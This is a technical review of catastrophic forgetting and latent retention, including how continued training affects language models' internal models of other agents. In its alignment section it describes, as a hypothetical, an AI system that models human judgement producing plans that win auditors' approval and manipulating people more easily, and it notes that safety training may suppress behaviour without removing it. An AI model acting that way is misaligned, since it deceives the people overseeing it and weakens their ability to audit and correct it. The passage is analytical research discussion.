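# Catastrophic Forgetting and Latent Retention: What Further Training Does to a Network's Models of Other Minds

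## What forgetting means in a neural network, and why it matters for models of other minds

Catastrophic forgetting is a neural network's steep loss of performance on an earlier task after further training on something else. Researchers have described it since 1989, and *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) cites reports of it in image classifiers, reinforcement-learning agents (programs that learn by trial and reward) and large language models.

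The word "forgetting" covers two different events, though. The network may have lost the information behind the old skill, or it may still hold that information but no longer turn it into the right output. A falling test score doesn't show which happened. The same ambiguity applies to a network's internal models of other agents, such as models of what a partner can do, what a user wants, or what a character in a story believes. If a network learned such models in one round of training, a later round that has no use for them might remove them, or might only stop them from affecting its output.

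### How continued training damages an old skill

A neural network is a long chain of simple calculations whose results depend on adjustable numbers, the weights. In training, the network produces an output for an example, and a loss function scores how wrong that output is. The gradient then gives, for every weight, how fast the loss would change if that weight rose a little, and each weight moves a small step the other way:

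$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla L(w)$$

Here $w$ stands for all the weights together, $L$ for the loss and $\eta$ for the size of the step.

Continued training is any further training of an already trained network on new data or a new objective. Fine-tuning, usually a shorter round on a narrower dataset, is the common case. The update rule stays the same, but $L$ is now computed only on the new examples. If the first round ended near a low point of the old loss and the second round shifts the weights by $\Delta$, the old loss rises by roughly $\tfrac{1}{2}\Delta^{\top}H\Delta$, where the matrix $H$ describes how sharply the old loss curves in each direction. Moving the weights in a flat direction barely affects the old skill, but moving them equally far in a sharply curved direction can ruin it, and the new gradient contains no information about which directions are sharply curved.

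Collisions are likely because old and new examples use the same weights. In a simple model of fact storage, Palit and colleagues show that a gradient step on a new fact also moves the internal state of every old fact, in proportion to how much the two inputs overlap. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) gives such interference as the usual explanation of forgetting, but explores a rival idea, that forgetting is at least partly a side effect of poor representations.

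A representation is the pattern of internal activity that an input produces in a network, and later layers use this pattern to compute the output. In *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026) make the common working assumption that each feature (a pattern in the data, such as the colour yellow) has its own direction in the space of possible activity. The activity for an input is the sum of these directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present. A later layer recovers a feature with a readout, a set of weights that lines up with the feature's direction.

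On this picture, continued training can harm a feature in two ways. It can shrink the feature's direction, or turn it toward the directions of other features, until no readout can cleanly separate the feature from the others. Later layers cannot repair this. Training can also move the direction while keeping it distinct. The old readout then no longer fits, but realigning the readout restores performance.

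### Four questions about a lost skill

To find out which kind of harm occurred, a researcher can ask four separate questions:

- Does the network still perform the task?
- Can another prompt or another output layer bring the skill out?
- Can a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the frozen network's internal activity, decode the information?
- Is relearning faster than first learning?

The answers can differ, as a toy example shows. Suppose a network that sorts animals has three units in its last hidden layer, one active for fur, one for feathers and one for scales. The output layer maps them, in that order, to mammal, bird and fish. If each signal shifts by one unit, so that fur activates the second unit, feathers the third and scales the first, but the output layer stays the same, the network labels every mammal a bird, every bird a fish and every fish a mammal. Accuracy falls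 from 100% to zero. Reordering the output layer's weights to match brings it back to 100%, and a fresh probe also scores 100% because it learns its own weights. Relearning only has to rearrange nine connections, whereas a network without the features would first have to learn to detect fur, feathers and scales.

Davari, Asadi and colleagues (2022) give a larger version of this example in *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*. They point out that such a permutation counts as total forgetting by the standard measure, even though the network has lost no knowledge about the data. Their alternative measure, representation forgetting, is the drop in a newly trained probe's accuracy on the old task.

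Probes can also miss knowledge that a network retains. Suppose a single weight scales the fur signal sent to the last hidden layer, and continued training pushes that weight to zero. A probe on that layer won't detect it, but the fur detector in an earlier layer is intact, and a few training steps on that weight restore the signal. Relearning can reveal this retained knowledge because it tests what the weights still hold, while a probe tests only the activity where a researcher attaches it.

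Results from real networks are also mixed. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* reports that recall of old facts collapsed during fine-tuning on new ones, partly recovered although the old facts never reappeared in the data, and then slowly eroded, so the result of a performance test depended on when it was run. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained small language models on an artificial grammar and then fine-tuned them on text that left out some of its rules. The models soon stopped producing the missing rules, but internally they still treated a missing rule as a synonym of the remaining ones. That equivalence broke down only after orders of magnitude more training. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) traces a three-point drop in commonsense accuracy to the way the test elicited answers, although the drop appeared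 in all 12 of its fine-tuned runs and looked like textbook forgetting.

Relearning experiments need a control for familiarity, because a network may learn a fact quickly just because it has already seen the names in it. Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, gave a small language model 576 invented facts under three conditions. The model learned some facts correctly, saw the names and answers for others without the link between them, and learned wrong answers for the rest. After identical further training had weakened recall, the model relearned the correctly learned facts faster than the facts whose parts it had only seen unlinked. Learning a wrong answer first gave no such advantage. By a rougher secondary estimate, relearning a fact took about 18% less training than learning it for the first time, a kind of reduction psychologists call savings.

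Erasure means the stored information itself is lost, so the network relearns it no faster than a comparable network that never had it. Latent retention means the information remains in the weights or internal activity, although the network's behaviour no longer shows it. Researchers call a drop in performance spurious forgetting when it reflects lost access to knowledge that is still stored.

Tulving and Pearlstone (1966), in *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, drew much the same distinction in psychology, between memories that are available, meaning still in storage, and memories that are accessible, meaning the person can retrieve them at that moment. They read lists of words to 929 high-school students, with each word or group of words under a category name such as "weapons". Half the students then saw the category names while they tried to recall the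 words. On a list of 48 words from 48 categories, the names raised average recall by 19.8 words, or 126%. Both groups had learned the list in the same way, so the extra words must have been in storage for the other group too, unless the names helped students to guess. Tulving and Pearlstone estimated that guessing would explain 0.16 of a word on the list with the second-smallest benefit, where the actual gain was more than ten times that. A hint in a prompt could likewise help a language model to guess, and a probe can learn something the network never used. Language-model researchers now borrow the distinction, though *When Context Changes* (2026) treats it as an analogy that does not replace tests of mechanism.

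### What an agent model is

An agent model is an internal representation of another agent's beliefs, goals, intentions or abilities. It can be quite simple. Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, trained an agent to play a cooking game in which it could decide whether its partner prepared ingredients or served soup. Partners differed in how fast they did each job, and the agent's only reward came from the soup the pair delivered. Nobody told the agent to track its partner, but linear probes could decode the partner's two speeds from the agent's memory state, poorly at the start of a game and better as the game went on.

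Language models supply a richer case, closer to theory of mind, the ability to attribute mental states to others and predict their behaviour from them. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) uses a story in which a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk and a coworker swaps it for almond milk while she is not looking, so she falsely believes it still holds oat milk. In Mistral-7B, a small model of the time, probes on some attention heads (components that carry information between words) classified statements as true or false from Noor's point of view with over 80% accuracy. When asked directly, the model answered only 33% of such false-belief questions correctly, compared with 95% when the character had seen the swap.

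That gap did not come from further training on other tasks. To show that a network once had a skill and lost it, researchers therefore need measurements from before and after the further training, not just a probe that succeeds where behaviour fails.

### Three ways an objective can stop using an agent model

A new objective can leave an agent model without work in three ways, and the expected damage differs between them.

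The new data may contain no other agents, for example when the cooking agent trains alone in its kitchen or the language model trains on arithmetic. Nothing in the input then activates the old agent model. In the simplified network that Masip and colleagues analyse, a feature that the new task never activates receives no gradient. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, can still make the feature fade, because no gradient rebuilds it.

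Other agents can be present but irrelevant, meaning that their minds do not affect the reward. The partner still works in the kitchen, but at a separate stove, and the reward counts only the agent's own soup. The language model still receives text about Noor, but every question is about what is in the pitcher. In both examples, the inputs keep activating the agent model, but the objective does not reward maintaining it. The closest case in the feature analysis is a feature that is active but uninformative for the new task, so training does not favor preserving capacity for it.

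Finally, the objective can penalise reliance on the agent model. In the cooking game, the designers deduct points whenever the agent gives slow and fast partners different jobs. In the language model example, they fine-tune the model to answer "almond milk" when the question is what Noor believes. This penalty acts on outputs, so a network can satisfy it by cutting the connection between the agent model and the output while leaving the agent model in place. Luo and colleagues similarly argue that suppressing an unwanted behaviour through safety training does not ensure that the representations behind it have gone.

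### Why the answer matters for alignment

Alignment research tries to make AI systems act as people intend, and much of it relies on systems that model people. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) urge caution about this and call for more work on designs without such models. Their main argument is that modelling people can make audits less reliable. Suppose an advanced system designs a city's transit network, and human experts find the plan convincing. Their approval is fair evidence that the plan is good if the system has no model of human judgement. But if it has such a model, the plan may appeal to them partly because it reflects what people tend to approve of, so their approval is no longer an independent check.

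They add that accurate models of people make manipulation easier, and that a programming error, such as an objective with its sign reversed, does more harm in a system whose knowledge bears directly on human values. They also worry that a detailed enough model of a person might itself deserve moral consideration, and that it might contain something that pursues its own goals, though they think modelling humans adds only a little to that last risk.

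The essay does not discuss continued training, but its advice depends on what such training does. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest that designers should probably decide early whether a system models humans. They also expect training on human text and video to produce human models far more readily than training in a generated virtual world. Language models learn from human text, so their designers have in effect already chosen to model humans. Designers could reverse that choice later if changing the training objective erased agent models, but not if the models remained latent. A fine-tuned system might show no sign of modelling people in any behavioural test and still retain a model of them that a new prompt or a short retraining could reactivate.

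These worries also require different tests. Moral consideration for a simulated person seems to depend on whether the network still computes the model of that person as it runs, which probes test better than relearning does. A model that sits unused in the weights poses a risk of manipulation mainly if something can bring it back into use.

There are also reasons to want a network to model other minds. Rabinowitz and colleagues, who in *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018) built a network that predicts what other agents will do from their past behaviour, expected such models to be important for value alignment and cooperation, and probably for machines' ethical decisions. Kumar and Garrabrant concede that without a model of people, it is hard to specify what a system should do or to see how it could work out what a vague request means. They add that human modelling may be the best route to good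 performance on many tasks, and they doubt that a system can avoid it completely, since even abstract puzzles carry traces of the people who set them.

On this view, erasure is the failure to worry about. If fine-tuning on spreadsheets made an assistant worse at inferring what its users want, its developers could restore the skill with a little retraining if it were latently retained, but would have to teach it again from the start if it had been erased.

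## What theory predicts for knowledge that new training does not use

### Damage through shared features

A linear model is the simplest setting in which new learning can spoil old knowledge. It has one weight per input feature, and its prediction is the weighted sum $w\cdot x$. Suppose it already predicts correctly for an old input $x_a$ and now trains on a new input $x_b$ with target $y_b$. Its error on the new input is $e = w\cdot x_b - y_b$. If the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}e^2$, the gradient is $e\,x_b$, so one training step changes the weights by $-\eta e\,x_b$. The prediction for the old input then changes by

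$$\Delta(w\cdot x_a) = -\eta\,(x_a\cdot x_b)\,e$$

The term $x_a\cdot x_b$ is the overlap, which we get by multiplying the two inputs feature by feature and adding up the results. If the overlap is 0, the old prediction does not change, however long training lasts. If the overlap is 0.3, the learning rate $\eta$ is 0.1 and the error is 1, the old prediction moves by 0.03 in one step.

Later steps do less damage because the error shrinks. If $x_b$ has length 1, each step removes a tenth of the remaining error. The old prediction has moved by about 0.2 after ten steps, and by 0.3 once the model has fully learned the new example. A smaller learning rate slows this damage but does not reduce the total.

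The formula does not depend on how long ago the model was last given $x_a$. It predicts that training damages unused knowledge through the features it shares with the new task, and that disuse alone does no harm. The same is true in the associative-memory model of Palit and colleagues. In a deep network, the formula holds approximately for small steps if each input is replaced by the gradient of the network's output for that input. The overlap then measures how much the two predictions depend on the same weights. Inputs that look nothing alike can still overlap because they pass through the same early layers.

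Real training also involves many examples, with errors in both directions. The effects of these errors on the old prediction largely cancel if the errors have no consistent relation to a shared feature, but they add up if the errors are mostly in the same direction when the feature is active.

### How fast disuse erodes a weight

The steady shrinkage from weight decay makes disuse itself costly. AdamW, an optimiser (a rule for turning gradients into weight changes) common in language-model training, applies this shrinkage separately from the gradient step, which is why researchers call it decoupled. A weight that receives no gradient at all follows

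$$w_t = (1-\eta\lambda)^t\,w_0$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the decay. *Straight to Zero* (2025) gives 0.1 as the typical value for large language models. The other numbers below are illustrations, not the settings of particular models.

| | Short fine-tuning run | Long run at pretraining scale |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate $\eta$ | 0.00001 | 0.0003 |
| Decay $\lambda$ | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Steps | 10,000 | 100,000 |
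| Share of the weight left | about 99% | about 5% |
| Steps until half is left | about 693,000 | about 23,000 |

Decay therefore barely shrinks an unused weight in ordinary fine-tuning but nearly removes it in a long run. The table assumes a constant learning rate, whereas most runs lower it. *Straight to Zero* stresses that the current value of $\eta\lambda$ does not determine how much an earlier update still contributes, so the calculation has to multiply the shrinkage factors over the whole schedule. If the learning rate in the long run fell linearly from 0.0003 to zero, about 22% of the weight would remain instead of 5%. Depth increases the effect of decay. A signal that passes through three unused weights in a row shrinks by the cube of the factor, so 99% becomes 97%, and 5% becomes roughly 0.01%.

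*How to set AdamW's weight decay as you scale model and dataset size* (Wang and Aitchison, 2024) describes the same process as a moving average. The current weights are an average of past updates, weighted toward recent ones, with a timescale of about $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps. That is a million steps in the short run above and about 33,000 in the long one. An update one timescale old counts 37% as much as a new one. In the paper's experiments with image classifiers and a small language model, the best timescale stayed roughly constant when measured in passes through the dataset, so the best $\lambda$ fell as the dataset grew. If a developer follows this rule, a larger run has a longer timescale in steps, but it covers about the same fraction of the run.

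### Forgetting outpaces decay

This calculation can be checked against forgetting measured in a language model. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) inserted benchmark questions into the training text of a model with 124 million weights, some of them 144 times, and then continued training on clean text. They measured how much better the model did on the inserted questions than on similar questions it had never seen. After 2.5 billion further tokens (words or pieces of words), the model still did better on the inserted questions at every level of repetition. After 12.5 billion, its accuracy showed no advantage, even on the questions it had seen 144 times.

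They also ran the clean phase with four strengths of weight decay. Stronger decay made forgetting much faster, with plots covering 120 steps for the strongest decay and 62,500 for the weakest. In all four runs the advantage faded faster than the product of the shrinkage factors, and the model also forgot without any decay. The calculation is therefore better as an estimate of the slowest plausible forgetting than as a forecast. Interference from new text probably accounts for much of the additional forgetting. When the model trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens instead of fresh text, the advantage levelled off above zero. The overlap formula suggests that this happens because a model that has fitted a fixed dataset makes smaller errors on it, so further training on that data changes everything else less.

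A larger language model, the openly documented OLMo-7B, showed the same pattern. Inserting each question into its training data four times raised its accuracy by 17 percentage points on average, and 25,000 steps of ordinary training then removed 87% of that gain. From the decay settings alone, Bordt and colleagues estimated that the finished OLMo-7B had probably forgotten the data from the first 40% of its training. For Llama 3 405B, a 2024 model from Meta, their estimate was the first 10%, assuming Meta used a decay of 0.1.

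These results concern individual benchmark questions, and Bordt and colleagues warn against extending them to other kinds of content. Their measures, loss and accuracy, would also miss savings in relearning. More importantly, a model that has forgotten the first 40% of its training text has not forgotten English, because the later text kept exercising it. An agent model is more like English than like a single question, because a great many examples support it. The updates that first built it can fade completely without harm as long as later data rebuild it, but it is at risk once they stop doing so.

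### Two complications: optimiser noise and normalisation

The calculation for an unused weight assumes a gradient of exactly zero. But AdamW can move a weight even when its gradients are tiny, because it divides a running average of each weight's gradient by an estimate of that gradient's usual size. As Wang and Aitchison explain, the size cancels, so the step depends mainly on the learning rate. A weight whose gradients are a thousand times smaller than its neighbour's can move just as far. Weight decay acts alone only when the gradient is zero, or so small that a tiny constant in the denominator outweighs it.

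Suppose a weight of 0.02 receives only small random gradients, independent from one step to the next. The steps partly cancel, so after $T$ steps the weight has typically moved by about $\eta\sqrt{T}$. In the short run from the table, that is 0.001, or 5% of the weight, five times what decay removes. In the long run, the noise levels off near 0.04 because decay shrinks it too, while the original 0.02 has decayed to 0.001. A detector that adds up many weights keeps a stronger signal relative to the noise, since independent noise partly averages out. With about 1,500 such weights contributing equally, the old signal and the noise would be of similar size after the long run.

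Normalisation layers, which rescale a network's internal activity to a standard size, can counteract a uniform shrinking of the weights. *Four Things Everyone Should Know to Improve Batch Normalization* (2019) notes that multiplying all the weights just before such a layer by a constant has almost no effect on the layer's output. If every signal shrinks to 5% of its strength, the layer scales them all back up.

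An unused signal, however, may shrink while training on the new task maintains the others. The outcome then depends on the kind of normalisation, as *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization* (van Laarhoven, 2017) explains. Layer normalisation, common in language models, rescales all the units in a layer together, so a signal that has shrunk twentyfold stays twenty times weaker than its neighbours. Batch normalisation rescales each unit separately over a batch of examples, and can restore a unit whose incoming weights have all shrunk by the same factor.

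Even where normalisation cancels the effect of shrinking the weights on the network's output, weight decay raises the effective learning rate, because a step of a given size turns a short weight vector further than a long one. In an experiment in *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* (2018), the effective rate fell tenfold over the first 50 passes through the data without decay, but with decay it stayed roughly constant within each stage of training. Decay can therefore keep an old feature easy to overwrite without weakening it.

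### Compression of what the labels do not need

Training can also remove information about inputs that the network still sees. If a classifier that sorts photos into cats and dogs keeps training long after it gets every training photo right, the activity in its last hidden layer tends to become the same for all cat photos, whatever the animal's colour or pose. The average activity patterns of the classes also spread out as evenly as possible, and the output weights line up with them. Researchers call this arrangement neural collapse. The averages of $K$ classes, measured from their common centre, span only $K-1$ dimensions, so a classifier with ten classes ends up using nine dimensions of a layer that may have 512.

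Collapse could remove a network's model of an agent from its last hidden layer. If a network is trained for long enough to label kitchen scenes by dish, its activity in that layer should be the same for a given soup whether the cook is fast or slow. Collapse describes only the last hidden layer's response to the training examples, so earlier layers may still distinguish the two cooks.

### Shallow and deep forgetting

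Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025), in *Heads Collapse, Features Stay*, use neural collapse to explain why networks often fail at an old task that a probe can still solve. They call the drop in the network's own accuracy shallow forgetting, and representation forgetting in the last hidden layer deep forgetting.

In the main experiments, image classifiers learned ten tasks in sequence, with varying amounts of replay (stored examples of old tasks mixed into the new training). A small store kept the old classes separable by a probe, but preserving the network's own accuracy took a far larger one. The gap between the probe's accuracy and the network's closed only when the store held nearly all the old data. Networks with prior training on a large image collection showed almost no deep forgetting, even with minimal replay. This makes latent retention in language models more plausible, since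 they also start from broad pretraining, though the evidence comes from images.

One variant is more relevant to language models, whose "classes" are the possible next tokens and far outnumber the dimensions of a layer. Lanzillotta and colleagues imitated this by reducing the last hidden layer to ten dimensions for tasks of 25 classes each. The classes were no longer evenly spaced, but the gap remained. With 5% replay and a single output layer for all classes, the network's own accuracy on old tasks fell by 52 points and a probe's by 26. When each task had its own output layer, the drops were only 18 and 15 points.

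#### Where old features go without replay

The theory starts from the active subspace, meaning the dimensions that the current classes span. Once the output weights lie entirely within this subspace, a small change in activity at right angles to it cannot affect the output, so the gradient of the loss is zero in those directions. The theory also assumes that examples of a forgotten task behave like out-of-distribution inputs, which the network never learned. For such inputs, the average activity of a class has no component in the active subspace. Measurements support this, since the old classes' component in the active subspace fell sharply soon after each switch of task, to the level of classes from tasks still to come.

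What remains of an old class then lies outside the active subspace, where only weight decay acts on it. If collapse sets in at step $t_0$, the average activity $\mu$ of the old class follows

$$\mu(t) = (1-\eta\lambda)^{t-t_0}\,\mu(t_0)$$

which is the formula for a single unused weight again. To see whether a probe could still tell two old classes apart, Lanzillotta and colleagues divide the squared distance between the class averages by the total spread within the classes. Without replay this signal-to-noise ratio scales as

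$$\frac{1}{1+\beta_t/(1-\eta\lambda)^{2(t-t_0)}}$$

where $\beta_t$ measures how large the current classes' activity patterns are. With no weight decay and a stable $\beta_t$, the ratio does not fall, and the old classes can stay separable indefinitely. With decay it heads towards zero. Decay also has a protective effect, because it keeps $\beta_t$, the source of the noise, from growing.

The decay in this formula is slow. In Lanzillotta and colleagues' experiments with a small ResNet (a standard image network) on the CIFAR-100 image set, each task took roughly 15,600 steps with $\eta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.0001$. Decay alone would leave 86% of the old signal after one further task and about a quarter after nine. The abrupt change at a task switch must therefore come from the new gradients before collapse begins. They acknowledge that their analysis leaves out this early phase, although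 much of the forgetting probably starts there.

The derivation also simplifies in ways that affect the predicted rate. It treats activity as roughly proportional to the weights, but the shrinkage compounds from layer to layer in a deep network without normalisation, and may partly cancel in one with normalisation. The argument about gradients applies only to current training examples. Extending it to old inputs requires a further assumption, because a change in shared early weights can move the activity those inputs produce in any direction.

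#### What the replay proof guarantees

With replay, Lanzillotta and colleagues prove that the signal-to-noise ratio does not vanish. They model the activity for an old class as a mixture of two extremes: a share $\pi$ behaves as if the network were training on all the old data, and the rest behaves as out-of-distribution. As training goes on, the ratio settles at a level proportional to

$$r^2 = \frac{\pi^2}{(1-\pi)^2}$$

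so any store of old examples that makes $\pi$ greater than zero preserves some separability for good.

The proof requires that the network has reached collapse, that the learning rate is small, and that every training batch represents old and new tasks equally. It also assumes the mixture model, including the premise that even a tiny store places old examples partly in the active subspace. That premise already contains much of the conclusion. A level above zero can also still be very low: $r^2$ is 1 when $\pi$ is one half, but only about 0.012 when $\pi$ is one tenth. The experiments are better evidence than the theorem that small stores help in practice.

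The output layer does worse because it has only a few stored examples to learn from, and these have collapsed almost to a point. Many possible boundaries between the classes would classify those examples correctly, but most of them fit the full range of old inputs poorly.

### How far representations drift over many tasks

Collapse describes where training ends. Kim, Kim and Sohn (2025), in *Measuring Representational Shifts in Continual Learning*, instead ask how representations change as later tasks accumulate. To set aside changes that a realigned readout could undo, they compare a layer's activity on the old inputs before and after further training, choose the linear map $T$ that best aligns the two, and take the largest mismatch that remains:

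$$D = \min_T \max_x \lVert h_{\text{before}}(x) - T\,h_{\text{after}}(x)\rVert$$

If $D$ is close to zero, any probe that worked before has an equally good counterpart afterwards, since the new probe can absorb the map. They prove that

$$D \le \mu\,c\,R\;\frac{\omega^2+\omega}{\omega^2+1}$$

Here $R$ is the size of the largest old activity pattern in the layer, and $\omega$ is the shift in the layer below relative to that layer's size. The constants $\mu$ and $c$ describe how much of a signal survives the network's weights and activation functions. The fraction rises from 0 to about 1.21 at $\omega \approx 2.4$ and then falls towards 1. (The paper prints a peak of 1.35, but its formula gives 1.21.) If, as the paper assumes, the shift grows in proportion to the number of later tasks, the bound rises during a forgetting phase and then levels off in a saturation phase. The paper also assumes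 that wider networks change less per task, and from this derives a limit on how soon saturation can begin. The limit is earlier for layers nearer the output and later for wider networks.

The bound is compatible with complete loss of knowledge, even though it levels off. $D$ cannot exceed $R$ even if the network has lost everything, because a map that multiplies everything by zero leaves a mismatch of exactly $R$. Both constants are at least 1, so the bound levels off at $R$ or above.

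Kim and colleagues ran more informative experiments, in which they trained ResNets on 50 small image tasks in a row and used probes to track what remained of the first. Probe accuracy fell over roughly the first ten further tasks and then stayed within a range, with a non-trivial amount of information about the first task still present. Later layers lost more and leveled off sooner, while wider networks took longer to level off. A probe on the last hidden layer is therefore likely to give the lowest estimate of what a network retains.

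### Predictions for absent, irrelevant and penalised agent models

When other agents are absent from the new data, the overlap formula predicts damage only where the agent model shares weights with the new task, most likely in the early layers that process all inputs and in the output layer. Weights that only the agent model uses get no gradient, so a short fine-tuning run should leave them almost intact, but a long run with weight decay could erase them. Optimiser noise adds to the damage if traces of the old features still appear in the data. Collapse does not directly compress the differences between agents, because no agents appear in the examples, but the theory of Lanzillotta and colleagues predicts that the output will soon stop responding to those differences. A short run is therefore likely to result in latent retention, which replaying even a few old examples should make more secure.

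If agents are present but irrelevant to the new task, their features stay active, and the new errors change the weights that read those features. Suppose the old output depended on a partner's speed through a readout weight $u$. The new target does not depend on speed, so any contribution from speed is now an error that pushes $u$ towards zero. With $\eta = 0.1$ and a speed signal of strength 1, only about 0.5% of $u$ is left after 50 steps, so behaviour changes fast.

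The detector survives if it starts out stronger than the readout. Let $v$ be the strength of the detector and $u$ that of the readout, so that speed affects the output by the product $uv$. With small gradient steps and no decay, training drives this product to zero but leaves $u^2 - v^2$ unchanged. If $v$ starts at 2 and $u$ at 1, the readout vanishes and the detector keeps a strength of 1.73, so a probe would still find the partner's speed. If the starting values are swapped, the detector vanishes and the readout survives. A probe on that unit would find nothing, although the strong readout would still speed up relearning. Training with a new output layer whose weights start near zero hardly changes the detector.

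Over a longer run, knowledge should degrade more when its inputs still appear in training but the labels no longer depend on it than when those inputs are absent, at least in the last layers. The active features keep producing noisy gradients, neural collapse removes differences that don't affect the labels, and no gradient restores what weight decay removes. In replay theory, stored examples protect a distinction only if their labels still depend on it, so replaying a story about Noor that ends with a question about the pitcher would not protect a model of Noor's beliefs.

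A penalty on using the agent model produces larger and more consistent errors, so the overlap formula predicts the fastest change in behaviour. The two-weight calculation still applies, since the penalty falls on the product $uv$. If another part of the new task needs the same detector, its gradients will rebuild $v$, and the network can avoid the penalty only by cutting or cancelling the readout. The penalty also stops acting on the weights once the output no longer depends on the agent model. From then on, only decay, optimiser noise, compression and interference from the rest of the task affect the detector, as they would if the agent's mind were merely irrelevant.

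## Tests of skill before and after further training

### The first demonstrations

*Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes the experiment that made catastrophic forgetting widely known. McCloskey and Cohen (1989) trained a network until it correctly answered 17 "ones" addition facts, such as 4 + 1 and 1 + 7, and then trained it only on 17 "twos" facts, such as 4 + 2 and 2 + 7. Its score on the ones facts fell from 100% to 20% within five rounds of the new training, to 1% after ten, and to zero by the fifteenth.

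McCloskey and Cohen also simulated an older experiment in which people learned to pair nonsense syllables with one set of adjectives and then with another. The people lost the first pairs gradually, but the network again lost them abruptly. Ratcliff (1990) found the same abrupt loss in networks of several types and sizes.

The order of training caused the loss, not a lack of capacity. *APECS*, a paper on associative learning and memory, points out that a network that alternates between two such sets eventually learns both. French also cites early work in which networks pretrained on random samples from a highly regular domain no longer forgot catastrophically when they learned more of it.

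Both founding studies counted an answer as forgotten unless every output unit came within 0.5 of its target. Hetherington and Seidenberg later measured relearning time instead. They found that networks that failed this test completely could often relearn the old material very quickly, though French adds that later studies also found deeper losses.

### The same questions before and after each stage

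Developers first train a large language model on a huge body of text, a stage called pretraining, which produces a base model. Later stages, called post-training, may add instruction tuning (training on requests paired with good answers) or training on worked reasoning. Some developers also continue pretraining on narrower text, such as code. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026) measured what models forget during these later stages. They compared almost 30 pairs of open models, one from before a stage and one from after it, on close to 100 sets of questions.

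Harmon and colleagues tracked each question separately because an average can hide losses. A model that forgets one US president and learns another keeps the same score. They therefore define forgetting as the share of questions that a model answered correctly before a training stage and wrongly after it, and they call the opposite change backward transfer.

Most of the tests are multiple-choice, so some apparent forgetting is a lucky guess that did not repeat. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions with four options each. It gets 800 right before a stage of training and 700 right after it, with 150 answers changing from right to wrong and 50 from wrong to right. Raw forgetting, the share of all questions that changed from right to wrong, is 15%, although average accuracy fell by only 10 points.

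To correct for luck, Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows an answer or guesses at random. With four options, wrong guesses are three times as common as lucky ones, so the 200 errors before the stage imply about 67 lucky guesses. After the stage the model gets 30% of all questions wrong, so chance should turn about 20 of those 67 into errors. That leaves 130 questions, or 13%. With $k$ options and accuracy $a$, the share to subtract is

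$$\frac{1-a_{\text{before}}}{k-1}\,(1-a_{\text{after}})$$

This correction is probably too small. A model that had to guess an answer before the stage will often have to guess again afterwards, and a random guess among four options fails 75% of the time, not 30%. If the model still knew none of those 67 answers, 50 new errors would be due to chance, and corrected forgetting would be 10%. Harmon and colleagues checked their measure against one that counts only answers that agreed across repeated runs. The two correlated closely, which supports the comparison between stages more than the exact percentages.

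The table gives corrected forgetting as a share of all questions. The ranges run from the least to the most affected model.

| Training stage | Forgetting over all categories | Worst category in any model |
|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining on code or mathematics | 6.4–12.9% | Liberal arts, 20.0% |
| Instruction tuning | 6.7–13.0% | Culture, 25.3% |
| Reasoning training of a base model | 5.4–21.4% | Culture, 29.0% |
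| Reasoning training of an instruction-tuned model, little data | 2.6–7.7% | Culture, 12.1% |
| Reasoning training of an instruction-tuned model, much data | 1.3–28.8% | Culture, 49.9% |

Most of these losses are far milder than the collapse of the ones facts. OpenMath2, a model with 8 billion weights trained heavily on mathematics, lost the most. It forgot the answers to 28.8% of all questions, more than half of the 54.5% it had truly known. Two models trained on reasoning about code lost 14.9% and 17.7%, while three trained on a broader mix lost between 2.9% and 12.6%. Larger models usually lost less. The smaller losses with broader data fit the theory that knowledge survives when later training keeps using it.

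The category names can be misleading. "Culture" consists of just two tests, one about sports and one about film recommendations, so its large losses are weak evidence about culture in general. Of all the tests, Social IQa, which covers reasoning about social situations, comes closest to testing agent models, but Harmon and colleagues averaged it into a "language" category with tests of sarcasm, translation errors and other topics. Later parts of this report cover studies that test theory of mind separately.

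Some of the measured loss came from the format of the prompts and answers. When Harmon and colleagues put bare questions to code-trained base models in a chat format, forgetting looked severe, but it was much lower when the prompt included a few worked examples. Some models wrote the right answer inside a piece of code, where the scoring program missed it, or gave a number when the test required a letter. Using a second language model to extract the answers reduced the most extreme losses but left the overall trends unchanged. Harmon and colleagues therefore warn that their measure may reflect a failure to draw out knowledge the model still has. Comparing answers question by question shows which ones changed, but each change could come from erasure or from spurious forgetting.

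### Replay, capacity and learning rate

Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, define forgetting as a change in a model's outputs on old data. This definition suggests a direct remedy, which is to penalise such changes during fine-tuning. Their penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

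Here $p(y)$ is the probability that the old model gives to a possible next token $y$, and $q(y)$ is the new model's probability for the same token. The divergence is zero when the two models give every token the same probability.

The penalty needs old data, but a language model can generate that data itself. Marek and colleagues trained a model with 2 million weights on four tasks in sequence: adding numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits, and adding modulo 1,000. With ordinary training, accuracy on earlier tasks collapsed with each new task. In a second run, they froze a copy of the model before each new task and used it to generate examples of the old tasks for replay, and the model forgot none of the earlier tasks.

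The method also worked on ordinary text. Marek and colleagues pretrained a model with 205 million weights on 30 billion tokens of general text, then fine-tuned it on 10 million tokens of mathematics. Forgetting was lowest with the KL penalty, whether the replayed text came from the real pretraining data or from the model itself. LoRA, a popular method that trains a small set of added weights, learned less mathematics than ordinary fine-tuning and forgot more.

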